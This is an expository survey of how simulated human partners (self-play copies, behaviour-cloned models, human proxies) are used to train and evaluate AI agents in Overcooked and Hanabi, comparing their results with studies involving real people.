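# Simulated human partners in human-AI coordination research and how they compare with real people

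## What a simulated human is and where it enters an experiment

A simulated human is a program or formula that takes a person's place in an experiment. Researchers who build AI systems to work with people use simulated humans because these systems need far more practice and testing than people can supply. A simulated human may be a copy of the system itself, a model fitted to recordings of people, a set of varied artificial players, or an equation that describes how people choose. None of these behaves exactly like a person, and the differences can change what an experiment appears to show.

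One simple example is a cooking game in which two players make soup by carrying ingredients around a single narrow loop. In *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) trained AI agents to play this game with copies of themselves. The agents scored very well with their copies, but agents of this kind got in the way when they played with people. For each errand, the agent had learned to go around the loop in one direction. People had no fixed preference and often came from the other side, so the two kept colliding until the person gave way. Training hadn't discouraged the agent's habit because its copy had always gone the same way.

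Carroll and colleagues report this as something they noticed while watching games, and they give no count. Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021) ran a study with their own version of the game for *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, and one player described much the same thing afterwards, writing that some partners "seemed to get 'stuck' until I moved out of their way".

### Why researchers simulate people

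Game-playing agents of this kind learn by trial and error, which takes a great deal of play. In one of Carroll and colleagues' training methods, each agent trained for 5 to 11 million steps, depending on the kitchen. A step is one move by each player. Their recordings of people playing together came to about 18,000 steps per kitchen. Strouse and colleagues trained their agents for a billion steps, which took the computers three to eight days. Their human participants played 300 steps a minute, so a person would need more than six years of nonstop play to give one agent that much practice.

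Testing needs less play than training, but it still takes time and money. Strouse and colleagues recruited 114 people for sessions that averaged 31 minutes, and paid each of them 4 dollars plus a bonus that averaged 6.74 dollars. A laboratory can hardly repeat this every time somebody changes a setting, to check whether the agent has improved. Strouse and colleagues therefore first scored their agents with other artificial players, as a "cheap proxy" for people, and used those scores to choose which agents to test with participants.

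The same difficulty comes up outside games. *Can LLM User-Proxies Stand In for Humans in Reliance Measurement?* (2026) discusses studies of how readily people accept an AI system's answer without looking it up, and notes that repeating such a study for every revision of the model or interface would require new participants. *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans* (2026) accepts that involving people could slow research down. It proposes using simulated people for quick screening and early drafts, and keeping real participants for the evaluation itself.

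Simulated humans also make experiments easier to repeat. People learn as they play, and a participant who has worked out one agent's habits cannot forget them before meeting the next. A program can start every game from the same state, and another laboratory can run the same test years later. *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues, 2025) describes a public competition that relies on this repeatability. Each entrant registers an experiment in advance, then plays 1,000 games of the card game Hanabi with the same artificial partners. The organisers keep those partners on their own servers so nobody can tune an agent to them beforehand.

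Researchers still choose simulated partners because of expense. Simmons, De Ath and Everson (2026) built the partners in *Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control* from published figures on human reaction times and perception because, they say, live human feedback and large recordings are expensive.

### Policies, rewards and shared payoffs

An agent, in this literature, is a program that chooses actions. Its policy is the rule by which it chooses: given what the agent has observed so far, the policy assigns a probability to each available action. A reward is a number that the game returns after a step, such as points for a finished dish. Reinforcement learning is a family of methods that adjust a policy over many rounds of play so that the total reward rises. Dizdarević and colleagues call the quantity to raise the expected return. Written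 out term by term, it is

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\big[r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \gamma^2 r_3 + \dots + \gamma^{H-1} r_H\big]$$

Here $r_1$ is the reward after the first step, $r_2$ the reward after the second and so on, $H$ is the number of steps in the game, and $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1 that can make later rewards count for less. $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over any chance in the policies and the game.

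The $\pi$ in this formula is a joint policy, meaning the policies of all the players. In a two-player game, an agent's return is therefore defined only with a particular partner. If $\pi_A$ is the agent's policy and $\pi_P$ is the partner's, then $J(\pi_A, \pi_P)$ can rise or fall when the partner changes, even if the agent stays the same. Researchers call the policy that maximizes $J$ with a fixed partner the best response to that partner. It may be a poor response to a different partner.

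In a common-payoff game, all players receive the same reward. Nobody can gain at a partner's expense, so a low score means that the players lacked skill, failed to coordinate or had bad luck. Much of the research studies zero-shot coordination, in which players must coordinate with partners they have never played with before. Researchers have tested this mainly in two common-payoff games.

### Overcooked

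The first is a simplified version of *Overcooked*, a commercial video game about running a kitchen. Carroll and colleagues built this version for their 2019 experiments. Two chefs move around a grid, put three onions in a pot, leave the soup to cook for 20 steps, collect it in a dish and carry it to a serving area. Each soup they serve earns both players a reward of 20. At every step, each player takes one of six actions: move up, down, left or right, stay still, or interact. The effect of interacting depends on the tile the player faces and what they hold, so the same action can take an onion from a dispenser, set it on a counter or drop it in a pot. Dispensers never run out, and a player can carry only one item at a time. Two players cannot occupy the same tile, as stated in the instructions to participants in *CooT* (2025), so they can block each other.

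Scores from the two studies are not directly comparable. Carroll and colleagues add up the reward over 400 steps, so a score of 200 means ten soups. Strouse and colleagues, whose version has tomatoes instead of onions, count deliveries over 540 steps when both players are programs and 300 when one is a person. Both groups also gave agents small extra rewards during training for intermediate actions, such as putting an ingredient in a pot.

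Five kitchens, or layouts, have become standard. Each poses a different coordination problem.

| Layout | Kitchen | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | One small shared room in which either player can do every job | Moving about without colliding |
| Asymmetric Advantages | Two separate rooms; one has its ingredients close to the pots and its serving area far away, the other the reverse | Whether each player takes the jobs that suit their side |
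| Coordination Ring | A single narrow loop | Agreeing on a direction, since players who go opposite ways block each other |
| Forced Coordination | Two separate rooms; one has the onions and dishes, the other the pots and serving area | Working out a joint plan, since neither player can serve a soup alone |
| Counter Circuit | A long loop around a central counter | Finding the less obvious plan of passing onions over the counter instead of carrying them round |

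*Mastering Zero-Shot Interactions in Cooperative and Competitive Simultaneous Games* (2024) separates low-level coordination (staying out of each other's way) from high-level coordination (dividing up the work). Cramped Room involves almost only low-level coordination. Forced Coordination removes collisions and leaves only the division of work, but it is awkward to learn in because the player with the onions gets no reward until the other player knows how to use them, and the other player cannot practise until onions arrive.

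Both players can see the whole kitchen. Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025) observe in *OvercookedV2* that players with no private information might not need to communicate.

### Hanabi

Hanabi, a cooperative card game for two to five players, makes communication the main difficulty. Bard, Foerster and colleagues (2019) proposed it as a test for AI in *The Hanabi Challenge*, which gives the full rules. The deck has 50 cards in five colours. Each colour has three 1s, two each of the 2s, 3s and 4s, and one 5. Players try to build one stack per colour, in order from 1 to 5. They hold their cards facing outwards, so they can see their partners' hands but not their own. Each player has five cards in games of two or three players and four in larger games.

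On each turn a player does one of three things.

- Give a hint. The player names a colour or a rank and points out every card in one partner's hand that matches it. This costs one of the eight information tokens that the group starts with.
- Discard a card. This recovers a token, and the player draws a replacement.
- Play a card. If it is the next one in its colour it joins the stack. If it is not, the card is lost and so is one of the group's three lives.

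Completing a stack also recovers a token. The game ends when all five stacks are complete, when the group loses its third life, or when everyone has had one more turn after somebody draws the last card. The group scores one point for each card on the stacks, up to 25, or zero if it has lost all three lives. Bard and colleagues warn that much of the earlier research ignored the zero-score rule and counted the cards played before the failure, so older scores are not always comparable with newer ones.

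By their count, a group can give at most 29 hints in a game, which is too few to tell players both the colour and the rank of the 25 cards they need to play. Good players therefore read more into a hint than its literal content. Suppose a partner holds a red 1, which is playable, and a yellow 1, which is not. A hint about 1s would point to both cards, while a hint about red would point only to the red card, without giving its rank. The partner can still infer that the red card is probably playable, because there would otherwise be little reason to mention it. Experienced groups also use conventions, which are arbitrary shared habits that work only if both partners follow them. For instance, they might agree that a certain kind of hint refers to the most recently drawn card. A program that stands in for a human Hanabi player has to interpret hints as people do, as well as play the cards they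 would play.

### Three roles for a simulated human

A simulated human can serve as a training partner, as a test partner or as an assumed model of choice.

The training partner is whoever the agent plays with while it learns. Carroll and colleagues used a model of human play as the training partner and built it into the game. At each step, the software took a move from the agent and a move from the model, applied both, and returned the new state of the kitchen and the reward. The learning algorithm therefore handled the partner's moves as part of the environment, just like a soup finishing cooking. This training pushes the agent towards a best response to that particular partner. If the partner has habits that people do not have, the agent adapts to them, and its poor play with people can then look like a fault in the learning method.

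Researchers score the finished agent by pairing it with a test partner, which may be a real person. A simulated human that stands in for real participants in this role is called a human proxy. Carroll and colleagues divided their recordings of human play into two parts and fitted a separate model to each by behaviour cloning, which means learning to predict a person's next action from recordings. They used one model as the training partner and the other as the human proxy. Strouse and colleagues later split their own recordings in the same way. The split prevents an agent from training with the same model that researchers use to test it, but it does not remove errors that both models share. Carroll and colleagues judged that their two models were probably closer to each other than to a real person. An error in the human proxy does not change the agent, but it distorts the agent's score, because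 agents that suit the proxy's habits score well whether or not they suit people.

An assumed model of choice is a formula used in a calculation, and it never plays the game. In Overcooked and Hanabi, the rules define the reward. Outside games, an AI system may have to infer what a person wants from what the person does, which is called inverse reinforcement learning. To do this, it needs an assumption about how people act on what they want. The Stanford AI Lab gives the example of a choice between 100 dollars for certain and 130 dollars about 80% of the time. The gamble is worth 104 dollars on average, yet people tend to take the certain 100. An observer who assumes that people always maximise their average winnings has to conclude that this person wants something other than money. If the observer instead assumes that people are "noisily rational", usually choosing the better option but with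 some randomness (which the Boltzmann formula can express), the same choice looks like a mistake. Under a model that includes a dislike of risk, the choice is deliberate. Researchers call a mismatch between the assumed model and the way people choose misspecification. It causes errors in the inferred goals, because the calculation has to explain unexpected choices either as noise or as wishes that the person does not have.

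## Training an agent with copies of itself

The easiest simulated human to build is a copy of the agent itself. In self-play, one learning program controls every player in the game, so the agent always trains with partners that share its policy. Researchers need no recordings of people and no theory of how people choose. Self-play has produced superhuman players of competitive games such as chess, Go and poker. In cooperative games, it tends to produce agents that play very well with their copies and much worse with anyone else.

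### How copies develop conventions

At the start of training in Hanabi, two copies of an agent hint, discard and play more or less at random. Suppose that in a few early games one copy gives a hint about red, the other happens to play its newest card, and the card fits. Both copies receive a point. The learning algorithm then makes the hint a little more likely when the partner's newest card is playable, and makes playing the newest card a little more likely after a hint about red. Each change makes the other more likely to earn points. After enough games, the copies use a hint about red to mean "play your newest card".

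Nothing in the rules links the colour to the instruction. Blue would have worked just as well, and the copies might have settled on it from a different random start. Carroll and colleagues cite Hanabi agents that learned almost exactly this code, using "red" or "yellow" to mark the newest card as playable. Bard and colleagues found that separate runs of the same algorithm produced agents with different codes. One agent used colour hints to tell its partner that it could probably discard the fourth card, and another used the choice of colour to indicate which card to play.

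Self-play does not train the agent to drop such a code. In the previous section's notation, it searches for the policy $\pi$ with the highest $J(\pi, \pi)$, the score when both players use the same policy. It does not use $J(\pi, \pi_P)$, the score with a person. Once the code exists, a copy that departs from it scores lower, so further training strengthens the code.

Codes can also build on one another. *Off-Belief Learning* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a player who declines to play a card that a hint has marked as playable. If both partners share the code behind the hint, the refusal can itself become a signal that something else is more urgent. Self-play can stack such signals to any depth, whereas people usually reason only a few steps about what a partner is thinking, and fewer when they expect the partner to be inexperienced.

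### Why the same method works in competitive games

In a two-player zero-sum game, one player gains whatever the other loses. Carroll and colleagues compare such a game with a common-payoff game by drawing a small tree for each. In both, the AI moves left or right, and then the person does.

In the competitive tree, the AI assumes that the person will always choose the reply that is worst for it. It goes right because it would then receive 3, which is more than it would receive by going left. The person should then go left, which would give the AI 3. If the person mistakenly goes right, the AI receives 7.

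In the cooperative tree, both players receive the same payoff, and the AI assumes that the person will help it reach the highest one. That payoff, 8, is on the left, so the AI goes left and expects the person to go right. If the person goes left instead, both receive 1, the lowest payoff in the tree.

The AI was wrong about the person both times. The difference comes from what its plan guarantees. Write $u(a,b)$ for the AI's payoff when it chooses $a$ and the person replies with $b$. The competitive planner chooses $a$ to obtain

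$$\max_a \min_b u(a,b)$$

and the cooperative planner chooses $a$ to obtain

$$\max_a \max_b u(a,b).$$

The competitive value is the least the AI can get, because it assumes the most damaging reply. The cooperative value assumes the most helpful reply, so any other reply gives the team the same payoff or less.

Bard and colleagues give a related reason in terms of equilibria. An equilibrium is a set of policies in which no player can gain by changing only its own. A two-player zero-sum game may have several equilibria, but a player can use its policy from any of them and keep the same guaranteed payoff, so two agents trained separately don't need to have learned the same one. In a common-payoff game, agents that have learned different equilibria can do badly together. For example, everyone driving on the left is an equilibrium and so is everyone driving on the right, but a driver who keeps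 left can collide with an oncoming driver who keeps right.

Self-play can still succeed when people and programs are on the same side. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that mixed teams had done well in the video games *Dota* and Capture the Flag, but suggest that this success may have come from the programs' individual skill, with coordination contributing little. If that is right, how much self-play hurts a mixed team depends on how much of the payoff comes from coordinating with the partner.

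### The lever game

Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, reduce the problem to a one-move game. Two strangers each choose one of ten levers without communicating, and they receive the lever's payoff only if they choose the same one. Nine levers pay 1.0 and one pays 0.9. The levers have no labels or positions that both players could use to single one out, so the nine that pay 1.0 are indistinguishable.

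Two copies trained together can settle on any of the nine and collect 1.0 every time. They have no reason to choose the lever that pays less. Now pair one of these copies with an agent from another training run, which has also settled on one of the nine. If each lever is equally likely to emerge from training, the chance that both agents chose a particular one is $\frac{1}{9} \times \frac{1}{9}$. There are nine ways to match, so the chance of any match is

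$$9 \times \frac{1}{9} \times \frac{1}{9} = \frac{1}{9} \approx 0.11.$$

A match pays 1.0, so the expected payoff is also 0.11. If both agents had chosen the odd lever, they would have received 0.9 for certain.

Other-Play is a change to the training objective that leads an agent to that choice. Self-play looks for the joint policy that maximizes

$$J(\pi^1, \pi^2),$$

where $\pi^1$ and $\pi^2$ are the two players' parts. Other-Play maximizes

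$$\mathbb{E}_{\phi \sim \Phi}\, J(\pi^1, \phi(\pi^2)).$$

The set $\Phi$ contains every way of relabelling the game that leaves its rules and payoffs unchanged. In the lever game, these relabellings shuffle the nine levers that pay 1.0 among themselves. The odd lever stays fixed, since swapping it with another would change the payoffs. The agent still trains with a copy of its own policy, but the copy is relabelled with a random $\phi$ each time, and the agent has to score well on average over all the relabellings.

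To see the effect, let $p$ be the probability that the policy chooses the 0.9 lever. Both players choose it with probability $p^2$. With probability $(1-p)^2$ both choose among the other nine, and because the relabelling has scrambled the partner's preference, they match only one time in nine. The expected payoff is

$$0.9\,p^2 + \frac{(1-p)^2}{9}.$$

Under Other-Play, a policy that always picks the same 1.0 lever earns 0.11, while one that always picks the 0.9 lever earns 0.9, the maximum. Hu and colleagues ran Other-Play and self-play from 30 random starts. The Other-Play agents chose the 0.9 lever both in training and with partners from other runs. The self-play agents earned 1.0 in training but failed to coordinate with partners from other runs.

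"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination also proves that if one designer uses Other-Play, the partner's designer can do no better than to use it too. That result applies to two designers who reason the same way about a game without labels. People often coordinate using the features that such a game leaves out. Two friends trying to meet in New York without having agreed on a place can rely on a shared sense of which places stand out. If the levers were numbered, two people might well both choose number one, while an Other-Play agent would choose the lever that pays 0.9. Although the method removes habits that separately trained agents cannot share, it doesn't teach an agent the habits that people already have.

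In Hanabi, the relabellings are the 120 permutations of the five colours. During training, each player sees the colours through its own random permutation. A hint that one copy gives as red might reach the other as blue, so the copies can no longer use a particular colour as a secret instruction. But a code that treats all colours alike still works. One of Hu and colleagues' Other-Play agents used a hint of any colour to tell its partner to play the fifth card.

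### Off-belief learning

Off-belief learning, from the 2021 paper by Hu and colleagues, avoids conventions by changing how an agent interprets its partner's past actions. When a partner points out a green card, the holder learns that the card is green. This is grounded information because the rules guarantee it. If the two players have agreed to name a colour only when the card is playable, the holder can also infer that they should play it, but that inference depends entirely on the agreement.

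The method blocks the second message by having the agent interpret all past actions as if they came from a fixed policy $\pi_0$, usually one that acts at random. A random player would have named green whether or not the card was playable, so the hint reveals the colour and nothing else. The agent meanwhile assumes that all future actions will come from the policy $\pi_1$ that it is learning. If $h$ is what the agent has observed so far, its estimate of how well it will do from there is

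$$V(h) = \sum_{x} P(x \mid h, \pi_0)\, R(x, \pi_1).$$

The sum is over every full history $x$, including hidden cards, that is consistent with $h$. $P(x \mid h, \pi_0)$ is the probability of that history if $\pi_0$ had chosen the earlier actions, and $R(x, \pi_1)$ is the expected return from that point on if everyone plays $\pi_1$.

Off-belief learning must treat a partner's past and future actions differently. An agent trained as a best response to a random partner would also learn to ignore conventions, but it would have no reason to use a hint token, because a random partner wouldn't act on the hint. Off-belief training assumes that the partner will respond competently from then on, so the agent still learns to give useful hints.

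Hu and colleagues prove that, for a given $\pi_0$ and a fixed setting for how much randomness the learned policy keeps, the method has a single solution. Separate training runs should therefore reach the same policy, apart from learning errors. In Hanabi, the resulting agents scored 20.92 when playing with copies of themselves, which gives some idea of how well a team can do with literal hints alone. Researchers can then repeat the procedure with the finished policy as the new $\pi_0$ to produce a level-2 agent, which interprets past actions as those of a sensible player who takes hints literally. If its partner passes up a move that looks good, the agent infers that the partner saw a reason to.

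Hu and colleagues found that level 1 agents did better than agents trained with earlier methods when paired with a model trained to imitate human Hanabi players, and that higher levels did better still. That model was a simulated human, so this result alone does not show how the agents would do with people.

### What happens when separately trained Hanabi agents meet

Researchers look for private conventions through cross-play, in which they score an agent when it plays with agents from other training runs. Bard and colleagues took the ten best two-player agents from 50 independent runs of one algorithm and added an agent trained with another algorithm, Rainbow. Each pairing played 1,000 games. All of these agents scored at least 20 out of 25 with copies of themselves, but their scores dropped sharply when they played with one another, and some scored essentially zero with every other agent.

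Part of that drop comes from the zero-score rule, because the team loses a life whenever a misread hint leads to a wrong play. Bard and colleagues report that the rule makes a considerable difference when strangers play together, and probably much less when copies do, since copies rarely misread each other.

Separate training runs don't always produce different strategies. The Rainbow agents learned nearly the same strategy every time, mostly giving hints about rank to show that the newest card was playable. Bard and colleagues suspect that the agents' short memory left few alternatives. These agents would presumably have played well with one another, but a new partner would still have to learn that a hint about 3s could be an instruction to play the newest card. Agreement between runs of one algorithm is therefore weak evidence that a person could follow the resulting strategy.

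Hu and colleagues used cross-play to compare self-play with Other-Play. Their baseline was the Simplified Action Decoder, a strong self-play method at the time. They tested it with and without Other-Play, and with and without an extra training task in which the agent predicts whether each of its cards is playable or safe to discard. They trained 12 agents with each version, varying the network design, the random start or both.

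| Training method | Average score with own copy | Average score with separately trained agents |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| Self-play with Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| Self-play with card prediction | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| Self-play with card prediction and Other-Play | 24.06 | 22.07 |

The methods' scores with copies are almost identical, so those scores alone give no reason to prefer one method to another. The prediction task, which doesn't involve relabelling, helped more than Other-Play alone. Hu and colleagues think it encouraged agents to rely on what the hints literally reveal.

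### Other-Play with people

Hu and colleagues then recruited 20 members of a board game club who knew Hanabi but were not experts. Each person played one game with the best Other-Play agent and one with a published self-play agent, in random order and without being told anything about either agent. To reduce the effect of luck, the researchers used each deck twice, with a different person and a different agent each time.

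People averaged 15.75 points with the Other-Play agent and 9.15 with the self-play agent. They lost all three lives in 45% of games with Other-Play and 85% with self-play. Other-Play scored higher on 15 of the 20 decks, tied on two and scored lower on three. It was fairly clearly the better partner, but with so few games the size of its advantage is uncertain.

These averages include the points teams scored before losing their third life. Under the published rules, those games score zero, so the averages could not have exceeded 13.75 with Other-Play and 3.75 with self-play, even if every surviving team had scored a perfect 25. Other-Play made the agent a better partner for people, but teams still lost all three lives in nearly half of its games.

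Unlike some self-play agents, the one in this test could play with partners other than its copy. It scored 23.99 with its copy and 20.99 in cross-play, where its partners differed from it only in their random start. With people, it scored less than half its cross-play score. Hu and colleagues treat good cross-play as necessary for playing well with people, but this agent shows that it isn't sufficient, because agents trained with the same algorithm can share habits that people lack. In Overcooked, Carroll and colleagues' self-play agents also scored worse with people than with their copies.

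### What people read into a hint

An agent that has learned to take hints only literally may miss what human players imply by them. Fukushima, Xiong and Moradi Pari (2026), in *The Convention Gap*, looked for signs of such implied meaning in records of Hanabi games. For every card that someone played, they calculated the probability $\hat{p}$ that it would fail, given only the literal content of the hints and the cards the player could see. They then compared the average with what happened:

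$$\text{convention gap} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\hat{p}_i - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}y_i$$

$N$ is the number of cards played, and $y_i$ is 1 if card $i$ failed and 0 if it succeeded.

In their worked example, hints have established that a card is red or blue and that its rank is between 2 and 5. The red stack stands at 1 and the blue stack at 3, so the card is playable only if it is the red 2 or the blue 4. Eight unseen cards fit the hints, of which one is a red 2 and two are blue 4s. Taking the hints literally, the chance of failure is therefore 5 in 8. If people play cards like this and nearly always succeed, they must be using something other than the literal hints.

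| Who played the cards | Failures predicted from literal hints | Actual failures | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| People playing with people | 31.4% | 5.3% | +26.2 |
| People playing with AI partners | 39.1% | 22.7% | +16.4 |
| AI agents playing with AI agents | 8.0% | 8.6% | −0.6 |

Fukushima and colleagues prove that the gap approaches zero over many games if the shuffle is fair, the player uses only the record of the game, and the partner's choices convey nothing beyond their literal content. The large gap in human pairs is therefore evidence that their choices of hint conveyed something more. It doesn't prove that the pairs had a convention, because a partner who tends to point at playable cards would also produce a gap.

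The gap is small for the AI pairs because they played cautiously. They were rule-based programs, and 81.7% of the cards they played were certain to succeed on the literal evidence, so their games rarely tested whether either program could handle an implied meaning. People took many more apparent risks, but the cards they chose failed only about a third as often as the cards that looked safest on the literal evidence, which would have failed on 15.6% of the same turns.

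How well this worked depended on the partner. The human-AI games came from a 2017 experiment with three rule-based agents. Two, Full and Intentional, choose a hint by working out which action it should prompt from the person. The third, Outer, gives information without that reasoning. People took similar literal risks with all three, between 38% and 41% on average. Their plays failed 14.4% of the time with Full, 17.6% with Intentional and 34.4% with Outer. Fukushima and colleagues also found the contrast with Outer when they compared games by the same participant.

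The most striking contrast is in plays of cards that no hint had pointed to. With a human partner, these plays failed 22.3% of the time, against a literal prediction of 68.5%. With an AI partner, they failed 84.3% of the time, against a prediction of 72.2%, so people did worse than the literal odds. One possible explanation is that people saw signals the program had not sent, but the gap alone cannot establish this. These plays made up only about 5% of the total in both settings.

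The comparison between human pairs and mixed pairs has other weaknesses. The human pairs played on a website whose community publishes its own system of conventions, so they probably use more conventions than casual players do. The mixed games involved different people and much older agents, and two of the 228 participants supplied 53% of the human plays. Giving every participant equal weight narrows the gap with AI partners only slightly, to 14.6 points.

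Artificial agents can produce a large gap too. Fukushima and colleagues paired the published off-belief agents with copies of themselves and found a gap of 1.6 points at level 1, rising at every level to 21.7 at level 5. Those agents take risks on implied meanings and usually succeed, much as human pairs do. Games between copies cannot show whether the agents and a person would draw the same implications from a given hint.

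### A fair score with a partner people dislike

So far, a bad partner has meant a low team score. But a person can also dislike their partner when the team scores reasonably well, and the shared reward doesn't measure that dislike. Siu, Peña and colleagues (2021) measured team score and people's opinions of their partners separately in *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi*.

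Siu and colleagues recruited 29 adults. Each played a practice game, then three games with an Other-Play agent and three with SmartBot, a program that follows explicit rules written by a person. The participants did not know which agent they were playing with, and the order varied. After each game they rated statements about teamwork, trust and how well they and the agent understood each other. At the end they compared the two agents directly. The researchers expected Other-Play to score higher and participants to prefer it, because its designers had built it to play with unfamiliar partners.

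Scores did not differ significantly between the agents (p = 0.709), but preferences did. Participants favoured SmartBot in every direct comparison except mental workload, where opinion was split. They trusted it more, found it more reliable and thought it was the better Hanabi player. Some said Other-Play had demanded little effort because they had given up trying to work with it. One complained, "I gave him information and he just throws it away".

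Some participants disliked Other-Play even though they scored well with it. Three participants reached 24 of 25 possible points in a game with Other-Play, and all three gave SmartBot the strongest preference the scale allowed. One of them scored 70 points over three games with Other-Play and 35 with SmartBot.

The 19 participants who rated themselves most experienced gave Other-Play lower ratings for teamwork, comfort and mutual understanding than the ten novices did, but the two groups rated SmartBot about the same. Siu and colleagues suggest that experts rely on recognizing familiar situations, which is difficult with a partner whose moves they cannot interpret. Human players often agree on conventions before a game and review their play afterwards. Other-Play is optimized for a partner who has done neither and has instead trained to play with a stranger for the first time.

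The equal scores need some caution because a study of 29 people can miss a moderate difference, and Siu and colleagues did not control which decks each person received. They also tested only one agent of each kind, so they couldn't tell whether people disliked learned agents in general or just this one. *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (2025) describes later experiments with a wider range of agents, including SmartBot and off-belief agents of three levels. Other researchers have begun to treat people's opinions of their partner as an outcome in its own right. *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* (2026) had 94 people play Hanabi with a person, a rule-based agent and a learned agent to help develop questionnaires on how cooperative a partner seems.

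Tests with artificial partners would have given little indication of SmartBot's popularity. SmartBot assumes that its partner follows the same strategy it does. When Bard and colleagues paired it with their self-play agents, it crashed because the agents made moves that its rules treated as impossible. After simple repairs to SmartBot, these mixed teams scored zero.

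## Training an agent with a model fitted to recorded human play

An agent trained by self-play, with copies of itself as partners, never trains with a partner who plays like a person. In their 2019 Overcooked experiments, Carroll and colleagues instead trained agents with a clone, a model fitted to recordings of people by behaviour cloning. These agents outperformed self-play agents when each was paired with a human proxy. They also outperformed self-play agents when paired with real people, but by a smaller margin.

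### From recordings to two human models

The recorded players were workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs, who played in pairs for about 1,200 steps a game. Carroll and colleagues threw out games that ended early and games with a score that one person could roughly have reached alone (under 220 in Cramped Room), so the clones learned only from pairs who had worked together reasonably well. The remaining data were 12 games in Forced Coordination, 15 in Counter Circuit, 16 each in Cramped Room and Coordination Ring, and 17 in Asymmetric Advantages.

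For each kitchen, the researchers randomly divided the games between two models, the training partner and the human proxy. Each game produced two recordings, one per player, for a total of about 18,000 moves per model. The researchers held back 15% of these moves to check the fit.

A clone takes a description of the kitchen, $s$, and assigns a probability to each of the six actions. Fitting it means adjusting the network's parameters $\theta$ to make the following loss as small as possible:

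$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \pi_\theta(a_i \mid s_i)$$

Here $a_i$ is the action the person took in situation $s_i$, and $N$ is the number of recorded moves. A model that gave all six actions equal probability would have a loss of $\log 6$, or about 1.79. One that always gave the person's actual move a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69. The loss does not depend on the number of soups served, so a clone can predict people well and still serve few soups.

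Because they had few recordings, the researchers gave the clone 64 hand-picked features of the kitchen, such as the direction of the nearest onion, the partner's position and the state of each pot. These features describe only the present moment, so a clone of this kind has no memory of what its partner did earlier.

The clones sometimes got stuck, for instance by repeatedly walking into each other. Carroll and colleagues added a rule that made a clone act at random once it had stayed in the same position for three steps. As far as they could tell, the rule changed little else about how the clones played.

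The researchers fitted each model five times from different random starts, then picked one training partner and one proxy per kitchen by hand. They looked for a proxy that scored slightly higher than the training partner, because the proxy was meant to stand in for real people, who usually play somewhat better than the models that copy them. When paired with copies of themselves, most of the models matched an average person in the first three kitchens, but they did considerably worse in Forced Coordination and Counter Circuit. The proxy reflects the researchers' decisions about which games to keep, how to free a stuck player and which of the five fits to use, as well as the human recordings.

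### Training with a frozen clone

The clone does not change while the agent trains. Let $T(s' \mid s, a, a_H)$ be the probability that the kitchen moves from state $s$ to state $s'$ when the agent does $a$ and its partner does $a_H$. With a fixed clone $\pi_{BC}$ as the partner, the probability that the agent faces is

$$P(s' \mid s, a) = \sum_{a_H} \pi_{BC}(a_H \mid s)\, T(s' \mid s, a, a_H).$$

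Treating the clone as part of the environment let Carroll and colleagues use proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, to look for a best response to the clone.

Many agents trained with the clone from the beginning never learned to cook, because a competent clone can make soup without help and the agent could collect reward while doing very little. In four of the five kitchens, the researchers therefore began with self-play and phased the clone in. In Cramped Room, the agent played only with a copy of itself for the first 500,000 steps, and only with the clone after 3 million. Forced Coordination didn't need this preparation because neither player can score there alone. Most of the clone-trained agents therefore learned their basic skills through self-play, then trained with the clone to change how they used them.

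### Scores with the human proxy

Carroll and colleagues compared the clone-trained agents with agents trained by self-play and by population-based training. In their version of population-based training, three agents practise with one another, and altered copies of the best one periodically replace the worst. Each type of agent played 100 games of 400 steps with the proxy, and the researchers repeated the training five times.

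The self-play and population-based agents did very well with the partners they had trained with but far worse with the proxy. They struggled even to match the score of a clone playing in their place. The clone-trained agent did much better than either.

Some of the drop was unavoidable because the proxy cooks less efficiently than a trained agent, which limits what any partner can achieve with it. To find out how much of the drop came from this, the researchers trained another agent with the proxy itself and called its score the "gold standard". This score was lower than what self-play agents earned with their copies, but much higher than what agents trained without human data earned with the proxy. The clone-trained agent closed part of that gap, and Carroll and colleagues attributed the rest to differences between its clone and the proxy.

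The researchers also tested planning, which involves no trial-and-error learning. One planner worked out the best plan for both players, took the first step, saw what its partner did and planned again. It scored higher with a copy of itself than the reinforcement learning agents did with copies of themselves, but its score also collapsed with the proxy. Timing seemed to cause much of the drop, because the planner assumed its partner would move as efficiently as possible and the proxy was much slower.

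A second planner used a model of its partner to predict what the partner would do next. The score improved when Carroll and colleagues gave it the exact proxy it was about to play with. When they gave it the other clone instead, the planner and its partner got caught in loops that often lasted until the end of the game, and they scored little or nothing.

That failure occurred partly because the researchers, to keep the computation manageable, made every player in the planning experiments always choose its most probable action. Two players who act this way will repeat what they did before whenever they return to an earlier situation. The planner with the exact model was under the same restriction, though, so the error in the approximate model mattered too. The planning results cover only two kitchens, but they show that an approximate model of a partner can harm performance when the planner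 treats it as exact.

### Scores with people

For the user study, Carroll and colleagues recruited 60 people on Mechanical Turk. Each person played in all five kitchens with one type of agent (self-play, population-based or clone-trained). This between-subjects design stops people from carrying habits over from one type of agent to the next, but one group may happen to contain better players.

The clone-trained agent scored higher than the self-play and population-based agents in three kitchens and about the same as the better of them in the remaining two. An analysis of variance, which compares the differences between agents with the remaining variation among games, showed that agent type significantly affected scores (F(2,224) = 6.49, p < .01). In follow-up comparisons, the clone-trained agent scored higher than the self-play agent (p = .01) and the population-based agent (p < .01).

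The result from the simulation held with people, but the advantage was smaller. In some cases, the clone-trained agent and a person scored significantly higher than two people had. The human pairs were at a slight disadvantage in that comparison. Their games were longer and the researchers took their score at step 400, so they had no reason to hurry before then.

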